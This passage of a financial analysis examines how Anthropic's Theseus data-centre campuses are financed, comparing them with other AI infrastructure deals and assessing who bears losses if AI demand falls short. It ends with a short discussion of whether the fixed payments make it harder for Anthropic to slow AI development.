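According to the earlier example, a company that can raise money at 5% should normally own its buildings unless it expects them to lose most of their value. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can borrow more cheaply than almost any other company and still rent on a very large scale, so a lack of money cannot be the whole reason AI companies rent. Like Anthropic, these three companies probably also want buildings sooner than they could complete them.

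Google has also begun to share ownership with outside investors through Crux AI, its venture with Blackstone. Meta raised outside equity in a similar way at Hyperion, but the Hyperion venture only owns buildings, while Crux sells computing.

### How Theseus compares

| | Theseus | OpenAI at Abilene | Meta at Hyperion | SpaceX's Colossus | Google, Microsoft and Amazon, at sites they own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
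| **Who supplies the equity** | Macquarie's funds and GIC supply most. The rest is unknown | Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | SpaceX, plus outside investors for some chips | The company itself |
| **Who owns the building** | Macquarie's funds and GIC, perhaps with minority investors | The joint venture | The joint venture | SpaceX or its landlord | The company itself |
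| **Who owns the chips** | Unknown | Oracle | Meta or its suppliers (inferred) | SpaceX, and a special-purpose vehicle for some | The company itself |
| **Who guarantees payment** | Unknown | No known guarantor. Oracle owes the rent | Meta guarantees the residual value | No known guarantor | No guarantor needed |
| **Length of building lease** | "Long-term", but the number of years is unknown | 15 years, between Oracle and the venture | Four years, renewable up to 20 | None known. The planned chip lease was for five years | None |
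| **AI developer's upfront cash** | Unknown | None disclosed for the building or chips | Received $3bn at closing, but must pay a fifth of the cost | High for buildings, lower for leased chips | The full cost |
| **Who keeps the residual value** | The owners, unless the leases provide otherwise | The joint venture for buildings, Oracle for chips | Both owners gain, but Meta covers much of any fall for 16 years | SpaceX for what it owns, the vehicle for its chips | The company itself |

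Theseus looks most like the arrangement between Oracle and the owners of the Abilene campus, with Anthropic in Oracle's place. Infrastructure investors would own a campus, and Anthropic would rent it for many years as the single large tenant and probably arrange the chips. Anthropic would therefore not need an intermediary, whereas OpenAI has to buy its computing at Abilene from Oracle.

The layer is useful, though, because Oracle could offer its other customers any computing that OpenAI didn't want, and its credit helped to support the loans. Anthropic would have to support Theseus's loans itself or find a guarantor. The developers at Abilene had also begun construction by the time they raised most of their money, whereas Theseus had no site when its partners announced it.

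Hyperion, like Theseus, is a dedicated campus in which financial investors own most of the equity and an AI developer pays rent, but its investors have a smaller role. Meta owned the land, had started building and has 15 years of experience running data centres, and Blue Owl mainly supplied money. At Theseus, Macquarie's funds and GIC will develop and operate the sites as well as own them, so Anthropic is also paying for their experience.

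Meta has also kept much of an owner's role and risk. It holds a fifth of the equity, manages the construction and the property, and would cover part of any fall in the campus's value if it left. Anthropic has disclosed no stake in Theseus, no guarantee and no right to leave after four years. An ordinary 15- or 20-year lease would give Anthropic less freedom to leave than Meta has, but would leave its landlords with whatever the data centres are worth when it ends.

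Anthropic could not easily copy Meta's terms. Hyperion's lenders accepted a four-year lease because Meta, which has an AA− rating and a very profitable advertising business, promised to cover a loss in the data centre's value. The same promise from Anthropic would reassure lenders less, and without a guarantor they would probably insist on a longer lease.

The partners have left room for Theseus to move closer to Hyperion, because Anthropic could still supply part of the equity.

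## Who loses if demand for AI falls short?

Anthropic's shareholders would lose money first, because Anthropic must pay for most of its computing and buildings whether or not it has enough customers. It had about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its November share sale, so it could absorb a large shortfall before missing a rent payment. If it stopped paying, the owners of its data centres would lose money next, and then their lenders, unless a guarantor paid or another tenant moved in.

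Ordering too little computing is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It is offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

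Anthropic's own contracts are much longer. It can end its agreement with SpaceX by the middle of 2027, but it leases chips from Broadcom for five years, and some of its power and building agreements last twenty years. If Anthropic began a chip lease and a building lease of those lengths in 2028 and its customers left in 2029, it would owe rent on the chips until 2033 and on the building until 2048.

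Anthropic's revenue could also fall short even if customers use its models more. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A price war could be worse for Anthropic than losing customers, because Anthropic would earn less but still need the computing capacity to serve them.

### How fast Anthropic has to grow

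Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under existing commitments in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion, so without growth these payments would slightly exceed its revenue.

Anthropic also had operating expenses of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $23 billion a year, excluding compute and a non-cash charge for matching donations. Adding the commitments brings the total to $93.7 billion.

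| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | $52.5bn | −$41.2bn |
| 0% | $67.8bn | −$25.9bn |
| 6.5% | $79.6bn | −$14.1bn |
| 13% | $92.9bn | −$0.8bn |
| 23.5% (half the third-quarter rate) | $118.2bn | $24.5bn |
| 47% (the third-quarter rate) | $193.6bn | $99.9bn |

*Illustrative figures. They assume that other costs stay at $23 billion and that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments.*

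Growth of just over 13% a quarter would cover the year's costs. At half that rate, Anthropic would be about $14 billion short, which is less than 6% of its cash.

In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated a slower path on which Anthropic earns $81.7 billion over the same four quarters. That figure matches growth shrinking by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third. Anthropic would then be about $12 billion short, so even a sharp slowdown would not threaten its rent payments in the first year.

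The payments are larger in the following years. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves an average of about $117 billion a year.

If other costs stayed at $23 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 30% a year to cover all its costs until then. At 15% a year, it would be about $149 billion short, which would use up 60% of its cash. With no growth, it would be $261 billion short, slightly more than all its cash. If other costs rose in line with revenue, it would need growth closer to 40% a year.

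Anthropic would have to sustain growth of 30% or 40% a year for four years. That is slow for a company that grew by 47% in a single quarter, but Anthropic tells investors to expect its growth rate to decline.

Under the current contracts, the burden falls after 2030 to an average of about $30 billion a year until 2045. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. If those forecasts are accurate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower than in that scenario. He said this before Anthropic signed most of its current commitments. At the end of 2025, its commitments totalled only about $105 billion.

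### What Anthropic could cut first

Leaving SpaceX would be Anthropic's largest quick saving, at about $37 billion a year. That is more than the first-year shortfall if there were no growth, but the savings could not start until the spring of 2027.

Anthropic might also escape some of its other commitments. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total on 2 November came from contracts that can be cancelled, or that begin only if a supplier obtains financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a computing company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Anthropic does not control exits that depend on a supplier failing to meet a condition. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due in the first 12 months, so these exits would matter mainly from late 2027.

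Anthropic could save cash immediately by giving Broadcom notes instead of paying chip rent, but it would later owe the money with at least 9% interest. It could also sell more shares, though investors would probably pay much less for them in a slump.

Anthropic could also save money by cutting research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company used most of its compute in the first half of 2026 for research and development and less than a third to serve customers. Cutting research would free machines that Anthropic could use for customers in place of SpaceX's, though it would not reduce rent or minimum payments.

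### If Anthropic stopped paying rent

An American company that cannot pay its debts can reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets it choose which leases to keep. It normally has 120 days to decide on the lease of a commercial building, and a court can add another 90. It generally has to pay the rent that falls due before it decides.

A bankrupt tenant can keep a lease if it makes up the payments it missed and shows that it can pay in future. It can also transfer the lease to another company, usually even if the lease forbids this. Anthropic would probably keep the buildings it needed to serve paying customers, so bankruptcy might not empty every Theseus site.

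If the tenant rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and can claim some of the lost rent. The law limits that claim to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any rent already overdue. Unless it holds a deposit or other security, it shares what is left with the tenant's other unsecured creditors.

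In the earlier $10 billion example, the owners put in $3 billion and borrowed $7 billion at 6.5% over 15 years. Suppose the tenant pays $1.2 billion a year and rejects its 15-year lease after five years. The landlord can claim only $1.8 billion of the remaining $12 billion in rent. If unsecured creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, the landlord gets about $0.7 billion.

By then, the owners have received about $2.3 billion after loan payments, and the lenders are still owed $5.4 billion. How much each side recovers depends mostly on the price of the building.

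| Sale price of the building | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| $8bn | $5.4bn, in full | $3.4bn |
| $5bn | $5.4bn, in full | $0.4bn |
| $3bn | $3.7bn | Nothing |

*Illustrative figures, including the $0.7 billion from the tenant. They leave out selling costs and interest while the building is empty.*

The owners would break even on their original $3 billion if the building sold for a little over half its cost. They would do worse if the tenant failed earlier, because they would have collected less rent and owe more on the loan. Lenders would also have less protection at a project like River Bend, where debt paid for 95% of the cost.

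Anthropic's landlords may recover less than 40 cents on the dollar. The limit on claims applies to leases of land and buildings, not to chip leases or cloud contracts, so Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers could make much larger claims and leave a smaller share for the landlords.

A guarantor would change who bears the loss. The limit generally does not reduce what a solvent guarantor owes, so Google might have to pay far more of the rent at Hawesville than TeraWulf could claim from Anthropic. Google could seek repayment from Anthropic, but only alongside other unsecured creditors. The Theseus partners have not disclosed a guarantor.

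### Whose money the landlords and lenders invest

Macquarie invests its clients' money in Theseus, so those clients would bear most of its share of the loss. Pension funds and insurers are typical investors in infrastructure funds. Macquarie Group could lose fees, and its reputation would suffer, but it would lose capital only if it had invested its own money.

GIC would lose part of Singapore's reserves, and it would probably lose money on its Anthropic shares at the same time. The government spends part of the expected long-term return on those reserves, so a loss would eventually leave it slightly less to spend. GIC has said it manages well over US$100 billion, so a $1 billion loss on Theseus would be less than 1% of its portfolio.

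Savers can also be exposed without investing in a data centre fund. AI companies' bonds made up 5.14% of the main index of investment-grade American corporate bonds in late October, up from 2.73% at the start of 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). These bonds would be hard to avoid in an ordinary bond fund. Most come from large technology companies, which could keep paying if Anthropic failed, but the bonds would probably lose value.

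### Could the owners find another tenant?

The best evidence that the owners could find another tenant is that SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centres, rented to Anthropic, a competitor. Amazon's cloud business has sold its capacity into 2028, so a building with power would be easy to re-let in today's market. Global Data Center Hub also argues that a building Anthropic leases today could take whichever chips are available when it is finished.

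However, SpaceX found its tenant during a shortage, while Theseus's owners would be most likely to need a new one when other AI companies were cutting back too. Many of the smaller computing companies that might rent the building would be short of money, and a large cloud company could demand a low rent. "Purpose-built" features, such as a cooling system that suits one kind of chip, could add to the cost of changing tenants.

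If Anthropic failed, the outcome would depend on why. If its customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more data centres and might want Anthropic's. If businesses had stopped paying for AI, there would be too many data centres across the industry. AI campuses of this size are too new to have gone through such a slump, so nobody knows how far rents would fall.

The owners could accept a lower rent without defaulting on their debt. In the example, the loan payments are about $744 million a year, so a new tenant could pay 38% less than the old one and the lenders would still get their money. At that rent, the owners would get nothing until the loan was repaid.

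Power plants may be harder to reuse. Global Data Center Hub points out that the chips serve as collateral for a chip lease, while a gas plant built for Anthropic's data centres offers no similar fallback. A new tenant at the same site would solve that problem, and a plant with a grid connection could sell its power elsewhere.

### The cost of ordering too little

Anthropic says it has underestimated its computing needs in the past. When this happens, it can turn customers away or buy more computing at short notice. Short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, according to its prospectus.

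Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. Sacra calculates that each dollar of compute brought in $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%.

The $2.0 billion donation charge was the other main cause of the third-quarter loss. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

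Anthropic has not disclosed the premium it pays for short-term computing. If the premium was 13%, about $575 million of the quarter's $5.0 billion was extra cost, roughly as much as the operating loss. If it was 50%, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion.

Long leases can reduce this cost because a supplier with years of guaranteed income can borrow more cheaply and doesn't have to keep looking for customers. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its Anthropic Direct sites open.

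If short-term computing costs 50% more per month, a long contract saves money only if Anthropic needs the capacity for more than two-thirds of the term. Anthropic would have to need the chips for more than three years and four months of a five-year lease, and the building for more than 13 years of a twenty-year lease unless it can sublet the building.

Lost sales could cost Anthropic more than the premium. By the earlier rough estimate, a gigawatt of capacity earns Anthropic about $0.8 billion a month after compute costs, so a one-gigawatt shortage would cost nearly $10 billion a year. An empty one-gigawatt building would cost about $1.6 billion a year, if rent is 12% of the building's cost. Anthropic should therefore reserve more buildings than it expects to need as long as customers are waiting.

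The argument is much weaker for chips. Equipping that gigawatt costs about $28 billion, or $5.6 billion a year over five years, and the chips lose value even if Anthropic does not use them. Anthropic's strategy of committing to buildings early and chips later fits these costs well, but the buildings are still a risk, since 15 years of rent on an unused one would come to about $23 billion.

### What central banks and lenders have said

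In December 2025, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' growing use of debt could spread losses to lenders if asset prices fell. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. In July 2026, the Bank again named heavy borrowing by AI companies as a danger, as Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters.

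By November, the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's conclusion that this financing supports economic growth but makes the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

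The Bank also put these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. It is not a forecast of losses, because the companies will receive buildings and computing for much of the money.

Lenders became more selective even before the worst falls in AI shares, which added to the refinancing risk that the rating agency Moody's has identified. In September, buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but competed for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

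The riskiest borrowers suffered most. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that on 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5% and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally.

Stronger companies also had to pay more to borrow. On 5 November, the day of a record loss in the stock market's value, investment-grade AI bonds paid about 1.48 percentage points more than US government bonds, while other investment-grade bonds paid 0.77 points more. On a $7 billion loan, that 0.71-point difference would cost about $50 million a year. MarketWatch reports that the large supply of AI debt had been pushing up borrowing costs all year, so the fall in AI shares was not the only cause.

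Guarantees may not fully protect borrowers from tighter loan terms. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, describes banks tightening terms on AI infrastructure loans even when a large technology company guarantees repayment.

A rise in interest rates would increase Theseus's borrowing costs. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.30% on 14 October. If lenders had added the same margin they charged on Meta's El Paso campus, Theseus would have paid about 8.2%. At that rate, annual payments on the example's $7 billion loan would rise from $744 million to about $830 million, and the owners would have to accept a lower return or ask for more rent.

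Expensive debt can also leave Anthropic with too little computing capacity. Anthropic warns investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it their capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing.

Borrowing had become expensive for weaker companies, but debt markets were still open to some borrowers. Large technology companies took on $67 billion of new debt between late October and early November, and TeraWulf was planning a $5 billion bond sale in December. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue, though his own company, SpaceX, benefits if its competitors cannot build. Macquarie's funds and GIC would have an advantage over most developers when debt is expensive, because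 they could put in more equity and borrow less.

### Could the commitments make it harder to slow AI development?

A developer might want to delay more capable models to make them safer. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, although it supports an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic also tells investors that it could lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

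Large fixed payments make it more expensive for Anthropic to slow development while its rivals continue. If customers left for a rival's newer models, Anthropic's revenue would fall, but it would still owe an average of about $117 billion a year in the late 2020s. Owning the data centres would not solve this problem if Anthropic had borrowed to build them, because it would still have to repay the loans.

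However, the payments do not oblige Anthropic to train new models. It uses most of its compute for research, so training less would free machines to serve the customers it is turning away. That could offset some of the lost sales if customers still wanted its existing models. If every developer slowed down together, customers would have less reason to switch.

A company with $250 billion could probably afford to pause for a few months, but if Anthropic paused for several years while rivals continued, it might be unable to pay its landlords.
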